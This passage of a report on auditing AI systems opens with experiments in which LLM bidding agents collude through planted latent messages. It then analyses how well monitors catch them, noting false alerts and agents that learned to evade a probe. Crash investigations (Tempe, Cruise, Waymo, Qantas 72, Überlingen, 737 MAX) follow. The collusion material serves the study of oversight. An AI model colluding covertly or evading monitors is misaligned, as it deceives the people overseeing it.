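| Average, sender and receiver from the same family | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.781 |
| Average, sender and receiver from different families | 0.854 | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.629 |

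The mixed pairs needed an adapter between the two models. Kaur and colleagues tried three kinds, which gave nearly identical results (0.851 to 0.857). At 0.854, the monitor ranks an innocent case above a collusive one about one time in seven.

Compared with independent bidding, the latent messages reduced auction revenue by 11 to 12 credits for three of the model families and made very low bids 56 to 63 percentage points more common. With Vicuna-7B, revenue fell by only 0.6 credits.

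Four features of the design limit what the 0.993 means for real systems:

- The researchers planted the collusive signal. It was a single fixed message that they had prepared in advance to encourage low bids, so the test does not show that agents would invent such a signal or that the monitor would detect a different one.
- The receiving agent's instructions told it that a private message was coming and that it should work out the strategy behind it. An unprepared agent might have ignored the message.
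- The collusive cases combined text and latent collusion. If the two kinds were equally common, an anomaly score of 0.750 could mean that the monitor ranked latent cases perfectly and text cases at random, or that it did moderately well on both.
- The influence score assumed that a matched control was available for every message. A real platform would have to create one by rerunning the agent's decision without the message.

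Kaur and colleagues also tested auctions with 25 to 100 Qwen bidders, counting only latent collusion as positive. The combined monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.000, but the smallest auction size provided only two groups of test cases. The monitor also had the schedule of which pairs would exchange messages. With 100 bidders, it checked at most 20 messages. A platform without the schedule would have far more to check, since 9,900 sender–receiver pairs are possible.

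Finally, the researchers tried to stop the collusion. Telling the cartel's members to bid independently reduced the rate of low bids by only 2 percentage points, while giving a similar instruction to every agent reduced it by 29.5 points. Rerunning the cartel's decisions with neutral instructions and messages reduced it by 47.3 points. This fully restored normal bidding, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers used the same reruns to define normal bidding.

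### Why most alerts would be false

AUROC does not depend on how common collusion is, but the share of alerts that are correct does, as with the detectors for false V2V messages. Suppose a platform carries a million messages, of which 1,000 are collusive, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of the collusive messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would produce 900 true alerts and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

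A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect. Mohsin and Rahman measured a 45 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate for their probe. At those rates, a million messages, 1,000 of them collusive, would produce 450 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. About 4 per cent of the alerts would be right, and more than half of the collusive messages would go undetected.

A second test on the flagged messages works better if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that every test has the original rates of 90 and 5 per cent, and that a message raises an alert only if it fails every test.

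| Number of tests | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Collusive messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 100 |
| 2 | 810 | about 2,500 | 24% | 190 |
| 3 | 729 | about 125 | 85% | 271 |

If a person needs ten minutes to review an alert, the second test cuts review time from about 8,500 hours to about 550, but it misses another 90 collusive messages.

The gain from adding a second test shrinks quickly if both tests make the same mistakes. Suppose the second test also flags 30 per cent of the innocent messages flagged by the first, perhaps because both react to unusual topics. There would then be about 15,000 false alerts, and only 5 per cent of alerts would be right. Two probes that read the same activations are likely to have this problem. An anomaly score followed by a rerun with the message blocked is a better combination, because blocking an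 unusual but harmless message should not change what the receiver does.

An auditor can also count alerts for each pair of agents. If the monitor's errors were independent, a colluding pair that exchanged ten messages would have at least eight of them flagged 93 per cent of the time, while an innocent pair would almost never reach eight. In practice, an innocent agent that works in an unusual way may trigger the monitor every time. The auditor should therefore block or replace some of a suspicious pair's messages before accusing anyone.

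### When the monitor finds nothing

A message that passes the monitor is less likely to be collusive, but only to a limited degree. In the example, 100 of the 949,150 unflagged messages are collusive, or about one in 9,500, compared with one in 1,000 among all messages. If half of the collusive messages use a method the monitor cannot detect, the rate among unflagged messages is about one in 1,700.

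Nobody can measure how much collusion uses an unknown method, so a test's detection rate applies only to collusion like the kind tested. Colluders may also adapt. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which agents learned that a probe was monitoring them. The probe ranked them almost as well as before, but at a fixed threshold it could catch far fewer.

Some coordination leaves little for a message monitor to find. In 57 per cent of the attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued publicly for the group's goal before the vote. The GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment sent each other no messages, and only their prices could have revealed what they were doing.

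An auditor who finds no coordination should therefore report which channels and periods the audit covered and how strong an effect it could have detected. The auditor can estimate this sensitivity by planting known cases of several kinds, as in the tests of V2V detectors. If the audit finds none of 20 planted cases of tacit coordination, its failure to find any among the real agents is no evidence that they compete.

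## Reconstructing automated-vehicle crashes from recorded data

After a crash, investigators know the outcome and have to work back to the cause. With an automated vehicle, they can do this in five steps:

1. Preserve the data. Investigators take the vehicle out of service before new driving overwrites its recorder. They copy the logs, the exact software version, the map and the settings, and they secure records held elsewhere, such as exchanges with remote staff.
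2. Align the clocks of the different recorders.
3. Build a timeline with separate columns for what the car sensed, what its software inferred and what the car did.
4. Replay the recorded inputs through the same software version.
5. Change one factor at a time and see whether the outcome changes.

To align two clocks, investigators need at least two events that both devices recorded, because a single event shows the gap between the clocks but not whether the gap is changing. Suppose a camera's clock is 4.30 seconds ahead of the driving computer's at the moment of impact, and was 4.24 seconds ahead ten minutes earlier, when the car pulled away from a traffic light. The camera's clock gained 0.06 seconds on the computer's in those ten minutes, and a car at 20 m/s travels 1.2 metres in 0.06 seconds.

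Investigators can learn little from changing a replay until it reproduces the car's original decision. The replay also stops being realistic once the car's behaviour changes. If altered software brakes earlier, the car should be farther back a second later, but the recorded lidar points were still measured from its actual position. From then on, investigators need a simulation that generates new sensor data, and they have to check the simulation too.

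### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system (ADS) and an operator behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigator's final report.

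| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
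| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency, held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm, planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted a path from the new label. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could not predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk unless it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label.

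If the car hit her near the middle of its lane, the NTSB's measurements of the road imply that she walked about 9 metres across it in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m/s. Comparing any two of her positions a second apart would have shown that she was approaching that lane.

### When the car could still have stopped

Uber limited the ADS to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could build up by at most 5 m/s² each second (a limit of 5 m/s³). The car was travelling at about 19.8 m/s, or 71 km/h. Its shortest stop within those limits has two parts:

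- Braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and covers 19.8 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.4 metres.
- The car then slows from 14.9 m/s to a stop at 7 m/s², which takes 14.9²/(2 × 7) = 15.9 metres.

The total is about 41 metres, which the car covered in about 2.1 seconds at its original speed. At that point, the software still predicted that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane. Radar had detected the woman 3.5 seconds before that point, but the software did not recognise the emergency until 0.9 seconds after it.

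This calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly and that the car holds its speed until braking, although it had begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn. It also requires a full stop, when slowing down alone might have given her time to walk clear.

The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than its limits allowed. It then held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her that the delay had begun. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

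Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. The table shows roughly how fast the car would have hit her with and without the delay and the limits, assuming it braked as hard as each case allowed.

| | Uber's braking limits | Full braking at 9 m/s² |
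|---|---|---|
| One-second delay | 63 km/h (as recorded) | 58 km/h |
| No delay | 50 to 56 km/h | Stops 1 to 2 metres short |

Removing either the delay or the limits would have reduced the impact speed only modestly, but removing both might have prevented the crash. Investigators who changed only one factor at a time would have missed this, so they should also test combinations of factors that act at the same moment. Even without the delay and the limits, the car would have hit her at about 23 km/h if the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond.

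The car's original Volvo emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this system active, using 20 variations of the woman's path. In 17 of them, braking would have delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

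Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had changed both the path prediction and the emergency braking, so the simulation does not separate their effects. But four seconds is well over the 2.1 seconds needed under the old limits, which suggests better recognition and prediction would have been enough.

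### What the logs and the video each left out

The ADS data show that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and that the software then kept changing its interpretation. In the video from the forward-facing cameras, she appears only about two seconds before impact, starting with her shoes. Someone who had only the video might conclude that nobody could have detected her in time.

The video also made the road look darker than it was. Four days later, police re-enacted the scene at the same hour, with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same car at walking pace, could see the officer with the bicycle when the car was 194 metres from the crash site. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

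The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Police obtained records from streaming companies, which showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. The camera facing her did not show the phone during the drive, but it showed her looking down from about six seconds to about one second before impact.

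Investigators learned from interviews and company documents why one distracted operator was the main safeguard. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017 and rarely checked the cabin videos. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. An auditor who had only the ADS log would probably have blamed the discarded tracking history, which explains why the car failed to brake in time but not why the operator didn't intervene.

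### When the company controls the footage

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 6 metres with her trapped underneath.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the car had tracked the pedestrian correctly before the collision but then classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. According to Cruise, a mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

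Cruise and its owner, General Motors, also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes several versions of the footage.

| Available from | Footage | Includes the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | 14-second video | No |
| 10:04 p.m. | 21-second version, slowed down for the media | No |
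| 2:14 a.m. | 45-second video from nine cameras | Yes, in one of nine panes |

Police gave up the best chance to secure the evidence when they let Cruise take the car away, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video, instead of impounding it. Cruise then transferred the data at its own premises. Its staff did not learn that the full video was ready until 6:28 a.m., more than four hours after it became available.

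By that morning, more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging. While preparing for a video call with NHTSA, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to show the full video on the call without explaining it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after its leaders knew otherwise.

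NHTSA received the full video later that day. But Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and so did an update ten days after the crash, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. A regulator who trusted the written report would have had little reason to search the video's nine panes for a second movement.

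Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. For the written report, this admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, but it does not establish what each employee intended during the video calls.

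Quinn Emanuel could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. The law firm could identify who had opened the incident database, but not who had viewed the photographs of the scene. Investigators should therefore keep their own copy of anything a company shows them and ask for a written account of the crash up to the vehicle's final stop.

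In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for all video from 30 seconds before any reportable collision until the end of the event, including movement after the impact. It also asked for video of any remote assistance, and for the car's planned paths and predictions synchronised with the footage. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer fully.

### Testing whether a fix worked

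NHTSA made that demand because Waymo's robotaxis were passing stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

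Violations continued, and in January 2026 the Austin school district counted 24 since the start of the school year, including one on 12 January (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

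That does not yet show that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If the cars had committed 12 violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses before the fix and 15 in 50,000 afterwards, most violations would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen by three-quarters. In an earlier demand, NHTSA asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to calculate a rate.

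Waymo responded to the query by saying it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is weak evidence of success, because schools close for much of the summer and a car can break the law without getting a citation. The first known incident, in September 2025, led to no citation; Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

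Small tests are no better at detecting a rare failure. Waymo tested its software on the Austin district's buses in December 2025. At the rate assumed above, 12 violations in 10,000 encounters, unfixed cars would have about a 30 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a violation. An auditor would need about 2,500 clean encounters to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

The auditor also needs to sort the remaining incidents by cause. Some November incidents may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, so the auditor has to match each incident to the software version the car was running at the time.

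The immediate cause of the 12 January violation was different from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software fix could therefore have worked as intended without preventing this violation.

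Investigators could replay the incident with the worker's answer changed to "Yes", and then with no answer. If the car stays stopped in both cases, the wrong answer was necessary for the violation. Investigators would then need to find out what the worker saw on the screen, how long the worker had to reply, and why a human's "No" could override whatever the car's sensors had detected. If the car drives on even after a "Yes", the software still has a fault.

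Finally, replaying the incidents from before the fix can show whether the new software would have kept the cars stopped. A matched control should include buses with their lights off and stop arms folded, because a car that stays stopped for any parked bus would pass the first test but block the road. Cars that pass both tests could still fail in situations that nobody recorded, so the auditor needs the rate on real roads as well as the replay results.

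The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

### Who can read the data

Investigators of ordinary crashes can often read a car's event data recorder themselves, because US rules require manufacturers to make a retrieval tool commercially available. Investigators of ADS crashes usually depend on the company for the data, the software to display it and an explanation of what it means. In the Tempe investigation, Uber supplied the dataset and a playback of the sensor data. A playback only displays what the system recorded, so investigators would need the driving software to replay the data through the system.

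Records from other sources provide a partial check.

| Case | Outside record | What it could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Volvo's own control modules | The car's speed and motion | Uber's labels and predicted paths |
| San Francisco | Video posted on social media | Where the Cruise car finally stopped | Why it pulled forward |
| Austin | Cameras on the school bus | That the car passed the extended stop arms | What its software inferred about the bus |

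In San Francisco, a Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could tell the car had moved by comparing the social media video with footage from just before the impact. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, investigators also used outside footage, from a school's surveillance camera, along with the car's own, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

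These outside records all describe what the car did, but usually only the company's logs show what its software inferred. In the Tempe case, the NTSB found that Volvo's data on the car's motion matched Uber's, which makes wholesale falsification unlikely. Uber also had little reason to invent the labels in its logs, because they reflected badly on the company. Investigators cannot count on having either kind of reassurance in every case.

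Investigators who must rely on the company's software can still choose the tests. They can copy the raw files before the company processes them, watch engineers run the replay, and specify the variations on the day. They can also add a recording whose correct output they know, to check that the display leaves nothing out. Standard output formats, which the UN's new recorder rules call for, would let investigators read the stored data without the company's help, but investigators would still need the company's driving software to rerun a decision.

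## What aviation learned from instruments and links crews could not check

Airliners are a useful comparison for AI because they also act on sensor readings and radio messages that nobody on board can check. After an airline accident, government investigators take the aircraft's recorders and read the data themselves, whereas investigators of automated-vehicle crashes usually have to ask the company for its data.

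### What the recorders keep

A flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the control surfaces. A cockpit voice recorder stores conversations, radio calls, alarms and background noise. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian accident investigator's report on Qantas flight 72, describes both recorders from the flight's Airbus A330. The data recorder held about 1,100 kinds of measurement from 217 hours of flying, and the voice recorder held the last two hours of sound.

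Two hours was enough on that flight because the aircraft reached the terminal an hour after it first pitched down. A 30-minute recorder, which American rules then still allowed, would have overwritten the event. Even two hours can be too short on long flights, so the US regulator's rule, FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), raised the minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft. According to AvioRadar's *FAA introduces 25 hour cockpit voice recorders*, the rule does not cover aircraft already in service because the industry estimates that refitting them would cost up to six times as much as installing the recorder during production.

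When controllers started sending instructions as text over a radio data link, cockpit voice recorders missed that part of the conversation because microphones do not pick up text. FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) partly closed this gap. The rule doesn't require aircraft to have a data link, but an operator that installs one must record its messages for at least two hours. The FAA approves the set of messages to record when it certifies the equipment, so the rule can cover new kinds of message. The requirement took effect on 6 December 2010 for airlines and on 6 April 2012 for aircraft under the general operating rules.

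Airlines had objected that nobody could prove the crew had read a recorded message (Aviation Today, 2005). That was true, but a record of what arrived still lets an investigator rule out a wrong instruction from the ground, and the voice recording may show whether the crew discussed the message. The NTSB suggested a cockpit camera, which would have shown the message on the display, but the FAA did not require one.

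The larger gap is in older aircraft. Adding the recording function to one cost about $135,000, according to FAA's *Policy Regarding Datalink Communications Recording Requirements* (2015), and airlines were putting off data links to avoid the expense. The FAA wanted more aircraft to use data links, so it relaxed the rule. An aircraft built before the rule took effect now has to record messages only if no data-link equipment had been approved for its model by then (FAA's *Datalink Communications (DLC) Recording Requirements*). The change affected 2,116 aircraft, about 30 per cent of the American airline and charter fleet. Equipping them all would have cost about $286 million.

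In Europe the requirement covers commercial aircraft built since 8 April 2014, according to EASA's *Is my aircraft supposed to be able to record CPDLC communications?* (2020). An investigator who finds no text messages on a recorder therefore has to check the aircraft's age and equipment before concluding that nobody sent any. Air traffic control centres keep their own copies of the messages, and the FAA cited this as a reason not to require recorders to hold more than two hours of them.

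### Qantas 72: a filter that trusted the second false reading

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched nose down. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The flight computers had reacted to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down. The aircraft had three units that reported the angle. For most measurements the computers used the middle of three values, which one faulty unit cannot distort much. For the angle of attack they used the average of units 1 and 2, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sat together on one side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both of those sensors could be wrong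 at once, and the middle value would then be wrong even if the sensor on the other side was correct.

A filter was supposed to protect this average:

1. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a unit stayed wrong for more than one second, the computers rejected it for the rest of the flight.
3. After 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the third unit.

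The weakness was in the third step. The table follows the two false readings, or spikes, that the investigators used to reproduce the first dive.

| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s, first spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Less than 1 s, first spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s, second spike present | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

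At 26 degrees, the combined commands of two protective functions moved the elevators 10 degrees nose down. For nearly two seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect. In the two minutes before the dive, the crew had heard at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, but they had received no message that the flight computers might act on the same bad data.

The recorder could not show the pattern directly because it kept only one of the 16 angle-of-attack values that unit 1 sent each second, so spikes could begin and end between recorded samples. The investigators worked around this in two ways.

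First, they compared two recorders. For most kinds of data, the flight data recorder switched to another unit whenever unit 1 marked its data as invalid. A second recorder, which Qantas used for routine monitoring, mostly stayed with unit 1. The second recorder showed false attitude values for the rest of the flight, but the flight data recorder showed them for only about five seconds, so unit 1 must have marked most of them as invalid. False speed and altitude values appeared on both recorders, so unit 1 had sent those as valid. Someone who read only the flight data recorder could think that unit 1's attitude data had recovered after those five seconds, when the recorder had switched to another unit.

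Second, Airbus ran simulations that tested one explanation at a time. The recorded elevator movements fully explained the dive, which ruled out turbulence. The pilots' inputs did not explain those movements, but a pair of spikes 1.2 seconds apart did, if the second spike continued for about 0.4 seconds after the computers started accepting data again. Explaining the second dive required at least four spikes.

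A matching simulation shows that a pattern could have caused the event, but it doesn't prove that the pattern occurred. In this case, the recorded fault messages also fitted the explanation, and Airbus had no motive to invent a flaw in its own software.

The ATSB never found what triggered the spikes. Unit 1 had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, and had done so once before, in 2006, without affecting the flight path. Airbus could fix the filter without knowing the cause. An AI developer can likewise protect a system against a bad input before anyone knows where it came from.

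Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the filter in the early 1990s, but mainly against faults it already knew about. The ATSB concluded that a systematic test of all types of input, especially at the moments when the filter changed mode, could probably have found the flaw. It is realistic to require developers to test a small safety-critical component this way today. Nobody can test every combination of inputs to a neural network with millions of input values, but an auditor can still test the ordinary software around it, such as the rule for when to trust a sensor again.

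### Überlingen: two machines agreed and the controller could not see it

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance unit that exchanges signals with the units on nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, the units coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, air traffic controllers could not see these instructions on their screens and depended on the crews to report them by radio.

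On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, the German investigator.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both units warn of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; its unit says climb, and the Boeing's says descend |
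| 34 | The Boeing's crew begin to follow their unit |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's unit says to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev's unit says to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. One of the Tupolev's pilots had pointed out twice that the unit's advice was to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's manual gave air traffic control priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against the unit's advice.

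The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the visual collision warning, and his screen did not show that it was off. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning 128 seconds before the collision and tried to phone but could not get through.

Investigators could reconstruct how the two units had coordinated because each stored data about the other aircraft. The impact destroyed the Boeing's unit, but the Tupolev's held the essential data for both. Auditors of AI agents likewise have reason to collect logs from both ends of an exchange, in case one is lost.

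In October 2002 the BFU recommended that crews always follow the unit's advice, even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it also recommended developing an automatic link to show controllers the units' advice. The main argument for the link is that the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, partly because the radio channel was busy.

The timings suggest that the link might not have prevented this collision. The units' advice came just as the controller was finishing his first instruction, and seven seconds before his second. The BFU wanted radar displays to update at least every eight seconds, so advice sent through the radar could have arrived too late to stop the second instruction. The controller would also have had to notice it, and he did not notice an audible collision warning that sounded at his workstation 32 seconds before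 the collision.

Critics of the link also point out that it shows what the unit advised, not what the crew did. The controller would have seen "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending, and a further instruction from him might have added to the confusion. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, studied the idea for years after the accident, and control centres have not adopted it uniformly. The advice is clearly worth recording for investigators, but displaying it live is useful only if controllers know how to respond.

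Aviation put the machines first because the two units coordinate with each other and have fresher data than the controller. With a group of AI agents, the overseer's command has to take priority, because the agents' coordination may be the reason the overseer is stopping them. As in aviation, the order of priority needs to be settled in advance and written the same way in every manual.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a function missing from the manual

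Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The final report by KNKT, the Indonesian investigator, found that the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

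The flight data recorder had stored both sensors' readings, so anyone who looked at the data afterwards could easily see that they disagreed. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the sensors in flight and switch off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Qantas 72 shows why an auditor should also ask how such a comparison ends and what makes the system accept the sensor's readings again.

The Lion Air crew could not have recognised MCAS by name, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS command like a familiar fault and respond quickly. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering the nose-down movement without simulating the false sensor reading that caused it. The test pilots therefore never faced the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that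 came with the real fault.

Disclosure alone was not enough either. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim that MCAS used. They then struggled to move the tail by hand at high speed, the electric trim came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An AI developer that documents a hidden function should also test whether operators can control it under realistic conditions, including every alarm a fault would set off.

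The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew regained control by switching off the electric trim. Their written report left out important details, and nobody read the evidence on the flight recorder before the aircraft flew again the next morning.

### Why these investigations work

Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. Germany led the Überlingen investigation, with representatives from Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States.

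Air accident investigations do not assign blame, a rule set in both German and Australian law. This gives companies and witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. Courts and prosecutors deal with blame separately. A Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company after the Überlingen collision, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the 737 MAX.

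AI oversight could adopt this division most easily, because a government can create it by law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already does this for one kind of AI by providing for inspectors who investigate incidents without establishing blame or liability.

**People who know the technology take part.** The ATSB relied on Airbus, on the maker of the faulty unit, and on investigators from France and the United States. A manufacturer that helps investigate itself has a conflict of interest, so outside experts check its work. Experts can disagree, as they did over flight 302. Ethiopia's final report attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault, while the American and French investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. They published their objections, so readers can compare the arguments.

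This is harder to do for AI. Few people outside the leading developers know how their models were trained, and many of those people have worked for the developers or hope to. An investigator could borrow specialists from a rival company, but the developer would object to showing them its secrets.

**The recordings have legal protection.** Pilots' unions have long worried about what employers and others might do with cockpit audio, and the 25-hour recorder rule revived the debate. According to Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft*, the FAA replied that existing law limits the use of the recordings to safety investigations, but it acknowledged concerns about what happens once operators get them back.

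AI logs raise a wider privacy problem because they contain the conversations of customers who never agreed to take part in a safety system. A law could limit who may read the logs and for what purpose, but it should not keep the underlying facts out of court, because companies could then use an investigation to hide evidence. American aviation law offers a workable compromise by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of civil suits for damages while letting claimants use its factual reports.

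**Investigators publish their findings and follow up their recommendations.** Publishing lets others check the work. For example, *Review of the BFU’s Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) rebuilt the timeline in more detail from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. The ATSB cannot force anyone to follow a recommendation, but the recipient must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. A public page on the Qantas flaw lists Airbus as the flaw's owner and describes the fix (ATSB, 2011).

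Aviation also often fails to follow up on safety problems. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) recounts how two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in January 2001 after a controller contradicted a collision-avoidance unit's instruction. When the same conflict arose over Überlingen 17 months later, international rules still did not settle which instruction took priority. The NTSB recommended two-hour voice recorders in 1996, but the FAA did not require them until 2008.

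### Where AI differs

Twelve years would be far too slow for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times in a year. Airbus's filter stayed in service from 1992 until after the accident, so investigators could test the design that had failed. Customers cannot keep a copy of a model that runs only on the developer's servers, so investigators would need the law to require developers to preserve the exact model, instructions and settings after a serious incident. Fast updates also make faults quicker to fix, since a developer can correct every copy of a hosted model at once, while airlines have to modify aircraft one by one.

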